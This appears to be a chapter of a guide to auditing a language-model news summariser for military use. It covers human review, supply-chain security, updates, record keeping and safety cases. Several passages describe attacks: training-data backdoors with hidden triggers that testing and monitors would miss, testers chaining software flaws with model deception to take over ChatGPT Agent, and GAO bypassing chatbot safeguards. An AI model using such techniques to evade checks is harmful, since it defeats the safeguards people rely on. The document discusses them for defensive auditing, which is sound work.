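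Other accounts have changed the goal. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, published the same month, described it as helping "a commander" to process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, converted this to one decision every 3.6 seconds. That figure is the average gap between decisions for the whole unit. It would be the time for each decision only if one person made them all.

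In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, an officer of the corps, used "1,000 decisions an hour" differently again, as the name for a check held every 90 days. Observers stand over the analysts, who say whether they agree when the system labels an object a tank. This resembles a planted-error test, although people probably check more carefully when watched. Cogbill said the results improve every time but gave no figures.

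There is also no good evidence that the goal has been met. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command. He promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, in keeping with US policy on human judgement over force, and said that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. The statement does not give the number of decisions people make in an hour or the time they spend on each, though Vision of Humanity took it as apparent confirmation that the military had reached the goal.

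Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on the task. It may be plenty for confirming that a clear photograph shows a tank. In that time, someone who reads 240 words a minute could read a short news item of 288 words, but a 2,000-word article would take them more than eight minutes.

Reports of even shorter reviews are disputed. Vision of Humanity repeats the testimony of an Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender and added nothing but a "stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept.

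### Can human review be a real safeguard?

Khlaaf doubts that human reviewers catch the errors. "'Human-in-the-loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation," she said in comments published by the AI Now Institute. She argued that a model may base a conclusion on thousands of data points, too many for anyone to go through to work out whether the conclusion was wrong.

This argument is convincing for a system that rates a person as dangerous from years of phone records. It is weaker for a summary of one article, because an analyst can read the article. But it would also apply if the headquarters asked for a summary of a month's reports. At 1,000 a day, that is 30,000 documents, and an analyst could check only the few that the summary cited.

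Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, agree that the bias can make knowledgeable people commit obvious errors. They use cases from Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and Army and Navy air defence to argue that training, design and better processes can reduce it. The evidence on training is mixed. The West Point results fit the idea that it helps, but Qazi's physicians had been trained in AI and still did worse when given bad advice. AI-Rx concludes from that trial that automation bias is not an education problem, but this doesn't follow, because the trial included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

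There is a better case for changing the design. Analysts could read the article and record their own view before the flag appears, though this would take more time. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that showing the original sentence beside each of the summariser's flags would be better than adding a paragraph of explanation from the model.

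More time per case probably helps too. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, 20 people could review about 267 cases an hour. Reviewing 1,000 an hour would take 75 people, which would give up much of the staff savings that made the tool attractive.

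A more accurate model might not solve the problem either. Suppose a new version of the summariser invents a threat in one summary in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000. If the analysts then relax and catch 60% of the invented threats instead of 80%, an invented threat still gets through in one summary in 5,000. Auditors should therefore repeat the planted-error test after a major update, even one that has reduced the model's own error rate.

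Khlaaf's view is the right starting point for an audit, because a supplier who relies on human review should have to show that it works. A successful test shows this only for the conditions tested. Suppose analysts catch 90% of planted errors at 20 summaries an hour but only 60% at 80. The scope statement should then set a limit of 20 an hour, which the software could enforce by holding back the rest. This delay would make a warning more likely to arrive after the patrol has left, so the auditors would need to measure it as well.

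## Checking security, data, suppliers, updates and records

Suppose the summariser passes its accuracy test and the analysts catch 90% of the planted errors. Those results apply only to the model, instructions, filters and screens that the auditors tested. If the supplier later replaces the model, or someone empties the keyword list, the results describe a system that is no longer in use. The auditors therefore need to know what the system consists of, who can change each part, and whether anyone would notice a change.

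| Part | What the auditors establish | Evidence for the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its exact version, its supplier and any further training | A fingerprint of the model file, or a contract that fixes the version |
| Instructions and settings | The text that goes to the model with every article, and the threshold for a flag | A dated copy and the name of the person who approved it |
| Training data | Its sources, dates and languages, and who labelled it | The supplier's documents, and a list of what the supplier will not disclose |
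| Incoming data | Which feeds the tool reads, and whether corrections arrive | Several articles traced from the publisher to the analyst's screen |
| Surrounding software | Filters, word lists, screens and code from third parties | An inventory with version numbers and known flaws |
| People with access | Who can change any of these parts alone | A list of accounts, and a supervised attempt to make an unapproved change |

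A fingerprint is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file changes the code, so the auditors can compare fingerprints to check that the model on the ship is the one they tested. Brundage and colleagues tell auditors to also compare the system's configuration and context of use. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the auditors cannot take a fingerprint, but they could send it the same few articles every day and investigate if the summaries start to change.

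Training data is harder to check. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that commercial developers do not make all details of their training data public. An auditor may see more under the terms of access, but should list in the report whatever remains unknown.

Incoming data can be dangerously wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. In late February 2026, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the US military had classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the tool that held the note had no link to the official target database, and nobody updated the database entry.

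The military was using a language model to suggest targets in that campaign, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that sources blamed people for the strike. It adds that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have chosen this site in advance. Even a perfect model would have repeated the old classification if it had relied on that database. Auditors of the summariser should likewise check what happens when a newspaper withdraws a story after the analysts have read its summary.

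### How a security weakness becomes a safety hazard

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of how the US Air Force tests AI, uses the term "AI corruption" for deliberate or accidental manipulation of data, hardware or software that disables a system, exposes hidden information, or makes the system's results missing, inaccurate or misleading.

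The summariser's keyword search, which sends any article with words such as "mine" to an analyst, is easy to corrupt. In the earlier hazard table, it cut fatal mishaps from missed threats tenfold. But it depends on a short text file, and if an enemy or a careless update empties that file, the rating goes from 1C back to 1B. The model's measured error rate would still be correct, and the software would report no fault.

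Auditors can add "someone alters the keyword list" to the hazard table as a possible cause of missed threats. The developer could then require a second person to approve edits to the list, and send a made-up article about a sea mine through the system every morning to check that the article still reaches an analyst.

Tampering with what a model has learned is harder to detect. Someone who can add material to the training data may be able to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. The National Academies call it intractable to test for every possible trigger. The 3,000-article accuracy test would not help much. If the trigger occurred in one ordinary article in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 74% chance of missing it, and an attacker would probably choose something rarer.

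An upper bound of one error in 1,000 applies to articles drawn at random from the news feed, not to articles that an enemy writes after learning what the model gets wrong.

The National Academies recommend making such attacks difficult by restricting access to data and models. To catch attacks that lower overall performance, they recommend running a monitor alongside the system and having testers simulate an attack to see whether the monitor detects it. Such a monitor would probably miss a backdoor that hid reports about a single militia. The National Academies also point out that traditional weaknesses in software, networks and supply chains are often a bigger threat than the new attacks on AI.

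### The YOLOv7 review

Researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan published the code for YOLOv7, a vision model that finds and labels objects in images fast enough for live video. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) explains that developers had adopted this academic prototype for commercial and mission-critical work, although few such projects had had a rigorous security review.

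*YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes the firm's two-stage examination. In the first stage, two consultants mapped the data that enters the system, the boundaries it crosses and the people who might interfere with it. They identified twelve threat scenarios, which involved tampering with the dataset, the computer or the YOLO software. Two other consultants then reviewed the most exposed code by hand and with automated tools. Each stage took two engineer-weeks in May and June 2023.

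The reviewers reported twelve problems: five of high severity, two of medium, four of low and one informational. Seven concerned poor checks on incoming data. Engineers often download models, datasets and configuration files from public websites, and the software trusted such files completely. An attacker who altered one could, in some cases, run commands on the user's machine. Other flaws could let an attacker crash the system. The code had no automated tests, so the reviewers expected it to contain other faults they had not found.

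One of the twelve problems directly affects accuracy testing. YOLOv7's tools can convert a trained model into another format for deployment, but the conversion does not capture all of the model's logic. The reviewers found an input that produced different outputs before and after conversion. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a model that misbehaves only after conversion. Even without an attacker, an auditor who measured error rates on the original would have tested a different model from the one in use.

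Crighton and colleagues concluded that the code was unsuitable for applications that are security-critical or must always be available, such as autonomous vehicles. Trail of Bits stressed that it was not criticising the academics, who had never promised a finished product. The firm tried several times to reach the people who maintained the code but got no reply, and the problems were still unfixed when it announced the results in November 2023. Nobody had taken on the job of repairing the component, and a buyer should count that against it too.

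The review did not measure how well YOLOv7 recognises objects, and the reviewers did not have time to check every part of the model against the academic papers. They also did not examine a particular application, so their "high" severity does not mean the same thing as a High risk in the military matrix. A flaw that might ruin someone's computer if the software sorts holiday photographs might kill a pedestrian if it steers a car.

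To rate the hazard, an auditor would also need to estimate its frequency. Past frequency is a poor guide to deliberate attacks because an enemy who knows of a weakness might wait for a war to exploit it, whereas hardware such as disk drives also fails in peacetime.

The surrounding software can create risks in newer products as well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. When the testers combined these flaws with a method of misleading the model, they could get past those protections and control the computer the agent was using about half the time. Two teams checking the software and the model separately might both have approved the product.

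### Commercial models in military systems

The YOLOv7 reviewers could at least read the code, but Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that militaries cannot get equivalent assurance about commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Military and safety-critical systems require traceability, a record of everything that goes into a system throughout its development, so that the buyer can tell whether anyone has compromised it.

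A commercial model's training data comes from huge collections of web pages, and the developer may not know who wrote or changed the pages. Research cited in the paper shows that outsiders can get harmful examples into such collections. The people who label data and score the model's answers during training could also make the model worse at selected tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the buyer usually cannot find out who they were. A military that trains a commercial model further on its own documents inherits these problems. An adversary may also be able to study the public version to develop attacks that work on the military one.

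The paper's other main concern is personal data. Commercial models are trained on information about civilians, and an adversary might extract it or use the model to help identify and watch people. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military systems may need to be entirely separate from commercial models. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

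The argument shows that a buyer cannot rule out tampering, but not how likely tampering is. Most of the attacks it cites are research demonstrations rather than known sabotage of a military model in service. Its claim that attackers can get around a model's safeguards has more direct support. MeriTalk (2026) reports that in covert tests in spring 2026, GAO investigators bypassed the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information usable in an attack. GAO agreed, however, that it ran too few trials for statistical significance.

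Military secrecy makes independent checks even harder. The AI Now Institute points out that companies conceal how they develop their models, and the armed forces classify information about how they use them.

Supporters of commercial models answer that the armed forces need the best tools available. Sabin reports in the Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* that US Cyber Command intends to use the strongest models, whatever their country of origin, and is building infrastructure to switch between them. Switching would reduce its dependence on any one supplier, but would also give auditors a new model to test each time.

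Officials describe large practical gains from Maven, the targeting software. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a Pentagon official says that commanders can use one tool instead of the eight or nine systems they used to consult. Defense One (2026) divides strike planning into six steps, from a commander's request for options to the orders that go to units, and suggests that Maven speeds up at least some of them. These gains are good reasons to want the software, but they do not require a model of unknown origin.

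A military could build its own model, but Khlaaf and colleagues concede that this would not fix inaccuracy or stop attackers from extracting data through the model's outputs. They recommend that governments find out whether such models are feasible and more accurate before relying on them. A military's own model would also have far fewer users to notice its faults.

An auditor can settle this one system at a time. A commercial model may be defensible in the summariser if it reads only published news, runs on the ship's own computers and can only write text for analysts who check the originals. It would be much harder to defend in software that compiles target lists from secret intelligence, where a hidden fault could kill people and few reviewers could check the sources.

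### How an update can void a finding

In July 2025 the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* says this followed an apparent addition to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request. The new instruction was to "not shy away" from certain claims. Even an accurate audit completed the week before could have given users no warning of those answers.

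The US General Services Administration, which runs an AI platform for government staff, tests models without a system prompt, with one, and with one designed to provoke bad behaviour. It then approves whole "families" of models. This is a reasonable way to screen products for office work, but it cannot support a claim that the summariser invents a threat at most once in 1,000 summaries, because models in the same family may have different error rates.

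Changes outside the supplier's control can also reduce a model's accuracy. The National Academies warn that even an update to a sensor's software can alter the data enough to do this. For the summariser, the equivalent might be a newspaper's website redesign that causes the feed to drop the last paragraph of every article.

Requiring a full audit after each change would create a different danger by delaying security fixes. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) describes a weapons programme in which testing meant that security patches due within three weeks took months to install. Meanwhile, its operators had to use software with known vulnerabilities. At the other extreme, the Pentagon's 30-day rule for deploying new models leaves little time to test them.

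A developer can quickly check a patch that should not affect the summaries. They set the software to make the same choices every time, run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 articles, and have a program compare the results. If the results are identical, nobody needs to grade the summaries again. If they differ, the patch has changed more than it should have, and people need to examine the differences.

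This shortcut will not work for a new model, because the model will write different summaries. Testing it on 300 fresh articles could reveal a serious decline, but supporting the original claim again would require it to summarize about 3,000 articles without inventing a threat in any of them.

The audit report should therefore say in advance which changes require which tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
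|---|---|
| New model version, or further training | Error rates, then the planted-error test with analysts |
| New instructions, settings or flagging threshold | Error rates, including missed threats and false alarms |
| Conversion to another format, or a move to different hardware | Comparison of old and new outputs, then error rates if they differ |
| Changes to filters, keyword lists or name lists | The protection that the changed part provides |
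| New screen layout or a different way of ordering summaries | The planted-error test, and how long warnings take to arrive |
| New language, news source or method of scanning | Error rates for the new material |
| New users, heavier workload or new purpose | The scope and hazard analysis, then any tests they affect |
| New supplier, owner or person with power to change the system | Security checks and the inventory of parts |
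| Serious incident or newly discovered weakness | The hazard analysis and every result that relied on the failed protection |

### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions should remain valid only while stated conditions hold, such as the model version, its safety settings and how the developer deploys it. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would automatically become invalid or drop to a lower grade until someone had reviewed the change. Companies would tell their auditors about changes in advance.

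How often auditors check each part would depend on how fast it changes. They would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents when they happened, and use automated monitoring for things that can change daily, such as settings and user behaviour. The paper compares this to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

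Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI and caution auditors against overreacting. If every small patch voided the audit, managers might delay patches to keep their approval, and the system would become less secure.

For a narrow use, the claim under audit can be used to define a material change. A change to the summariser is material if it could raise the rate of invented threats above one in 1,000, or lower the share of errors that analysts catch below the figure in the risk rating. Changing the colour of the threat flags might therefore be material, unlike changing the colour of the menu.

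The crew should also know what to do after a lapse. If the supplier updates the model while the ship is at sea, they could return to the previous version, hide the flags or stop using the tool. Stopping has its own risks if analysts have come to depend on the summaries, so the auditors should agree on the fallback with the unit and test it beforehand.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away.

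Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. A letter to his family, dated 29 January 2025, offered condolences but did not explain how he died.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reports two responses from a spokesperson when journalists asked whether AI had contributed. The spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The internal investigation's finding offers little reassurance if the military could not know this.

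In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, takes the second statement to mean that the military kept no record of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind the strike. That may go too far, because Central Command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm, so it evidently had some records. The spokesperson may have lacked access to other records. But Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, found that the assessments did not cover the technology used to select targets.

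The case does not show that AI caused al-Rawi's death. An algorithm might have wrongly identified the car as a threat. Or the car might have been the intended target, and the people watching it might have failed to see a man beside it. An investigator would need records to tell which happened, because the first explanation would call for work on the model and the second for better checks for bystanders before a strike.

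For every warning based on the summariser, an auditor should require the unit to keep:

- a label saying that a model contributed, which stays with the text when someone copies it into another document
- the versions of the model, instructions, filters and word lists in use at that moment
- the article as the model received it, the full summary, and any flag before an analyst edited it
- the name of the reviewer, the time spent, whether the reviewer opened the original, and what other evidence they used
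- every later report, target list or order that used the warning.

Such labels already exist. Airwars reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven, used AI so routinely by 2025 that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. A label would not have helped al-Rawi's family if it had been lost when a planner copied a location into a strike plan.

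The unit must also keep the records long enough for later investigations. The condolence letter came almost a year after the strike, and the journalists published their findings more than two years after it. Software that deletes logs after 90 days would have erased the relevant ones before either date. Text records need little storage. If each article, summary and log entry took 50 kilobytes, the 36,000 from a deployment would take up 1.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The people whose work the logs record should not be able to edit them.

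Auditors can test the records by choosing 60 past warnings at random and asking the unit to trace each one back to the original article and the exact model version, then forward to everyone who used the warning. If the unit traces all 60, the auditors can be 95% confident that it can trace at least 95% of its warnings.

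## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

By this stage the auditors know roughly how often the summariser is wrong, how many of its errors the analysts catch and which changes would void those findings. They still have to judge whether the ship should use it. The risk left once every safeguard is in place is called the residual risk, and the auditors have to compare it with the most risk people are prepared to bear. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for generative models, so auditors have to start from the limits used in other fields.

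### Limits in other fields

Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, explains how engineers use IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. They estimate the equipment's risk without protection, compare it with the tolerable risk, and work out how much risk the protection must remove. Suppose a chemical tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and the tolerable rate is one burst in 10,000 years. The protection must cut the risk by a factor of 1,000, so if a shut-off valve is the only protection, it can fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

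The standard groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which level 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
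| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

The middle column is for systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as an airbag, and the right-hand column is for systems that act more often or all the time, such as an airliner's controls. The columns don't show how much risk is tolerable, so somebody has to decide that one burst in 10,000 years is acceptable before an engineer can work out which level the valve needs.

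In commercial aviation, the strictest limit applies to failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the working life of all aircraft of one type. All aircraft of a modern type together make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is about one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

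*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, who helped develop the atomic bomb and later founded much of modern risk analysis, set a limit on acceptable risk for nuclear power. He proposed that the yearly risk of death should never exceed one in 10,000 per person, about the level people accept in daily life, and that designers should aim for a risk at least a thousand times lower.

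British law also requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even when those risks are already below a numerical limit. Under the test from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, employers must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble required are grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The summariser's developer might need a week to show the original sentence beside each flag, and would have to do it under ALARP even if the tool already met its error limit. Paying two translators to reread every article might be grossly disproportionate, unless the articles were going to be used to choose targets.

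### How far the summariser is from these limits

The claim under audit allows an invented threat in one summary in 1,000. The hourly column is the fairer comparison for this rate, because a ship with 200 summaries a day receives one about every seven minutes. A supplier might cite the middle column instead, where the rate matches the strict end of SIL 2, but that column is for systems that act at most once a year.

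| Event | Rate per hour | Compared with the SIL 1 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with any hallucination, at GPT-4o's 1.5% | 0.125 | 12,500 times higher |
| Summary with an invented threat, at 1 in 1,000 | 0.0083 | About 830 times higher |
| Invented threat that analysts miss, at one in five | 0.0017 | About 170 times higher |
| Death caused by an invented threat, using the earlier guesses | 0.0000017 | About one-sixth |

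Only the last row falls within SIL 1, because the earlier guesses about how often an uncaught warning leads to an armed response, and how often that response kills someone, together lower the rate by a factor of 1,000. If those guesses are right, most of the safety comes from soldiers not shooting at everything they are warned about, and very little from the software. The resulting rate is still about 1,700 times aviation's limit, although a single aviation failure can kill hundreds of people.

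The comparison is rough. Safety integrity levels apply to protective functions, and the summariser is one only if the unit depends on it for warnings. The standard also requires a disciplined process at every phase of development, so a low failure rate alone would not qualify the summariser for a level. Khlaaf also points out that software does not fail at random. A model that misreads one Tagalog idiom may be right for a month and then wrong every day of a festival when people use that idiom.

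Testing alone cannot show that invented threats stay within SIL 1. By the same rule that gave 3,000 earlier, the auditors would need about 2.5 million summaries with no invented threats, and the ship would take 34 years to receive that many.

Aircraft have the same problem on a larger scale. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

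Regulators still certify aircraft because engineers have analysed the design before the test begins and can explain why it should work. If this analysis makes them 95% confident that the design contains no dangerous fault, *n* hours without failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. The first year also needs less evidence than the whole life of the fleet, because only a few aircraft are flying. If they will fly 100,000 hours in that year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and the first year's experience then provides evidence for the second.

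A language model's developer cannot supply the same prior confidence, because nobody understands the model well enough to explain why it should never report a threat that doesn't exist. Bloomfield and Rushby still think testing might be adequate for applications that pose no immediate danger to life, especially if the developer chose the training data carefully and added checks. A company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model has no control over the model's training data, so it can only add checks.

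### Who may accept the risk

In the American military, the level of a risk determines who must sign to accept it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88 Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) requires engineers to document acceptance of a known risk before exposing people, equipment or the environment to it. The last column of the table applies the rule to the summariser's three hazards as rated earlier, with their mitigations in place.

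| Risk level | Who accepts it | Summariser hazard |
|---|---|---|
| High | The acquisition executive of the service or of the whole department | Missed threat (1C) |
| Serious | An official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Invented threat (1D) |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | Mistranslated name (2D) |

A representative of the system's users must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. The instruction gives no such role to others the system might harm, such as villagers near a patrol.

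The rule gives programmes a reason to prefer a low rating. Counting the invented threat per summary instead of per deployment made it a Medium risk, which the programme manager could accept without senior approval. Auditors should therefore check the rating before the signature.

The job titles have changed since 2020. The Pentagon announced in November 2025 that it would turn its programme executive offices into portfolio acquisition executives (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Air Force finished the change in July 2026, with 17 of these executives (DefenseScoop, 2026). Serious risks there would presumably now go to them for acceptance, but an auditor should ask to see the delegation in writing. The U.S. Air Force says the change is meant to speed up delivery, so the official who accepts a Serious risk may also be under pressure to deliver on time.

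A signed risk acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment, according to slides on the policy from NDIA, a defence-industry association. If a new event increases the risk from a hazard, someone may have to accept it again. For systems already in service, the military standard, as quoted by the acquisition reference site AcqNotes, requires a new acceptance when accident reports or user feedback raise or lower a risk rating. A summariser whose supplier replaces the model every few months would need a new acceptance each time the change affected the risk.

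### What a safety case contains

Whoever approves the system needs to see why the auditors think the remaining risk is tolerable. In many safety-critical fields, the developer writes a safety case, which is an argument that the risk is tolerable for one stated use under stated conditions. Regulators often base their approval on it.

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this reactor will shut down safely after an earthquake". The writers divide it into sub-claims and keep dividing until each one rests on evidence, such as a test, a measurement or a calculation. At every step they must explain why the sub-claims, if true, would make the claim above them true. Readers often skip this explanation, but a flaw in it can make the case fail even when all the evidence is sound.

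People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may look only for evidence that supports it. They can counter this by searching for defeaters, specific doubts that would overturn a claim if correct. For the reactor, a defeater might be that the earthquake also cuts the power to the shutdown pumps. The writers then have to disprove the doubt, change the design or weaken the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case strong enough that no such doubt remains.

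They also say that developers of conventional systems have to show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that any functions nobody required do no harm. In an ordinary program, these unrequired functions might be a few unused ones from a software library. A language model that summarises Korean news can also write poems, give medical advice and produce code, so nearly everything it can do is unrequired.

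### A short safety case for the summariser

Suppose the top claim is that invented threats will cause fewer than one fatal mishap in 1,000 deployments when trained analysts use the tested version on the agreed languages and sources. The risk changes from High to Serious at that limit. The figures below are hypothetical, as before.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a threat in at most one summary in 1,000 | 3,000 summaries without an invented threat | A war has started since the test, and the news now reads differently |
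| A filter blocks nine in ten invented threats | Tests on invented threats collected during development | The model cites a real sentence that it has misread |
| Analysts catch four in five of the rest | They caught 80 of 100 planted errors | The planted errors were easier than those that get past the filter |
| At most one uncaught warning in 1,000 kills someone | Officers' estimates | Patrols are quicker to shoot in a crisis |
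| The system on the ship is the one the auditors tested | Fingerprints of the files and dated copies of the settings | Someone changes the filter and nobody notices |

With 36,000 summaries in a deployment, the argument multiplies the figures:

36,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/1,000 = 0.00072

This result is below the limit of 0.001, but the case still fails because the planted-error test leaves open that the true catch rate could be as low as 71%, which would raise the result to 0.00104.

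The argument also assumes that analysts catch the errors that get past the filter as often as they catch others, which is probably false. The filter removes the obvious inventions and leaves those that come with a real sentence from the article, which are the most convincing. If analysts caught only 40% of these, the result would be about 0.0022. Multiplying the results of the filter and analyst tests could therefore give the wrong answer even if both tests were accurate.

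The fourth sub-claim is the weakest because no measurement supports it. If one uncaught warning in 200 led to a death, the expected number of fatal mishaps would be 0.0036, more than three times the limit.

The auditors could fix some of this. They could repeat the planted-error test using only errors that had passed the filter, and run exercises in which patrols receive false warnings to see how often an officer orders them to fire. Alternatively, they could limit the top claim to something they can measure, such as that fewer than three unsupported warnings per deployment will reach a commander on average. That claim would hold even if analysts caught only 40% of the errors that passed the filter. The official who signs would then have to judge what three false warnings might lead to, which is more honest than presenting a guess about shootings as a finding.

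The case covers only invented threats. The filter does nothing about threats that the summaries leave out, so those would need a separate argument.

### Simple guards around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to trust the model as little as possible. A separate, simpler program, called a guard, checks what the model proposes and intervenes if a check fails. Engineers can analyse and test the guard by conventional methods, so the safety case can depend mainly on it.

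This works best when the guard needs no AI. Their example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Learned software can fly the drone in ways that nobody fully understands, while an ordinary navigation system checks its position and takes over if it reaches the boundary. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. A driverless shuttle on its own track, for example, does not need to recognise cyclists.

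The summariser's filter can be a guard of this kind. The model has to attach to each flag the exact sentence from the article, in the original language. A program short enough for an engineer to check every line then compares that sentence with the article character by character, and blocks the flag if there is no match.

The filter would not stop a misreading. If an article about a naval parade says that "the warships opened fire at noon", meaning a salute, the flag goes through because the sentence is in the article. To block it, the filter would have to distinguish a salute from an attack, which would probably require another language model.

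Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. A guard can easily check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit something, but the check depends on data about what is on the road, which usually only a learned system can provide. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown and back to bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard relying on the same data would have had the same problem.

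When no simple guard is good enough, a system can use several layers of protection. A nuclear power station has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that intervenes if conditions drift, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, but the limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rare. For the summariser, a second model could review doubtful flags before the exact-match program checks the rest. The auditors should not multiply the two models' error rates, because nobody can show that two learned systems fail independently.

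The nuclear comparison doesn't hold at the last layer, because a reactor is much safer once it has shut down and the summariser has no equivalent safe state. When a check fails, showing the flag may endanger villagers if it is false, and hiding it may endanger Marines if it is real. A better response is to send the article to someone who reads the language, if the ship has such a person and there is time.

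Restricting the model to the text it is given also helps, as the lower error rates for summaries suggested, but its output still needs checking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a system that repeatedly checked its own output while extracting data from scientific papers, and about 90% of what it extracted was correct. That may be a good result for a materials database, but the error rate is about 100 times higher than one in 1,000.

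### What cars and aircraft offer as models

Developers of self-driving cars and aircraft have done the most work on safety cases for learned systems. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address but does not set an acceptable accident rate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published an approach in 2023 whose overall goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. These documents help an auditor structure an argument, but none gives a tolerable rate of false threat warnings.

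Driving at least has a human safety record against which to compare automated systems. Bloomfield and Rushby put American road deaths at about 35,000 a year, with a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A self-driving car with one death per billion miles would be about ten times safer. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby give 4 × 10⁻⁷, apparently by mistake.

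Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept this. Herbert Diess, when he ran Volkswagen, said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although about 3,200 people were dying on German roads each year. They think the real target is 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which is at least about as strict as aviation's limit. They mention the reaction to a 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian under a driverless car run by Cruise, and the car dragged her several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate there, though its poor response to the accident was probably part of the reason.

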